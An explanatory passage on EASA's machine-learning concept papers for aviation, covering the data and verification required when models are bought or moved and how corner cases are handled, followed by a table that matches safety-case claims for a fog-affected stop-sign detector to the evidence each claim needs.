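Issue 02 of the machine-learning concept papers from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, was published in March 2024 and covers systems that assist people or work with them. A developer who buys a ready-made model must prepare a test dataset under the same data-management process as if they had trained the model themselves. If an approved model moves to another airport, the developer has to collect data on whatever differs there. Moving it to a different computer requires no new data, but the developer must verify the model again there. Car makers could usefully adopt the airport rule when they take a detector from Germany to Britain.

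EASA treats rare and ordinary cases together. Its *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, addresses corner cases along with data completeness and representativeness. In a conference paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how it connects to the safety assessment.

This guidance is not final either. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation, and invited comments until 12 August.

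### Matching claims to evidence

A safety case contains many separate claims, and a good result on an enriched set supports some of them much better than others. In the table, "suffices" applies only if the labels are correct and the images were not used in development.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Role of an enriched set |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a weakness in fog | Failures in fog, compared with results on ordinary images from the same source | Suffices |
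| The new version does better than the old one in real fog | Enough real foggy scenes, the same for both versions and chosen without using either | Suffices |
| The model misses at most 1% of stop signs in heavy fog | At least 300 independent scenes without a miss, or more if it misses any, with the mix of fog found in use | Suffices if the slice meets these conditions |
| The model meets its requirement down to a visibility of 100 metres | Images of increasing difficulty, checked against real scenes with measured visibility | Suffices with the real scenes; otherwise helps |
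| The model copes with an obscured sign in fog and low light | Enough independent scenes of that combination | Suffices, for that combination only |
| The field failure rate is below a limit | Results for each listed condition, how often each occurs, and a random sample of normal use | Helps |
| The car notices unfamiliar inputs | Conditions kept out of development, and random field data | Helps |
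| The car stops in time | Tests of the whole vehicle, including planning and brakes | Helps |
| The model copes with conditions nobody has listed | Random field data in large amounts | Helps only where a new condition resembles a tested one |
| False alarms are rare in ordinary driving | Long recordings of ordinary driving | Does not bear on the claim |
| The list of conditions is nearly complete | New random field data, compared with a list fixed beforehand | Does not bear on the claim |
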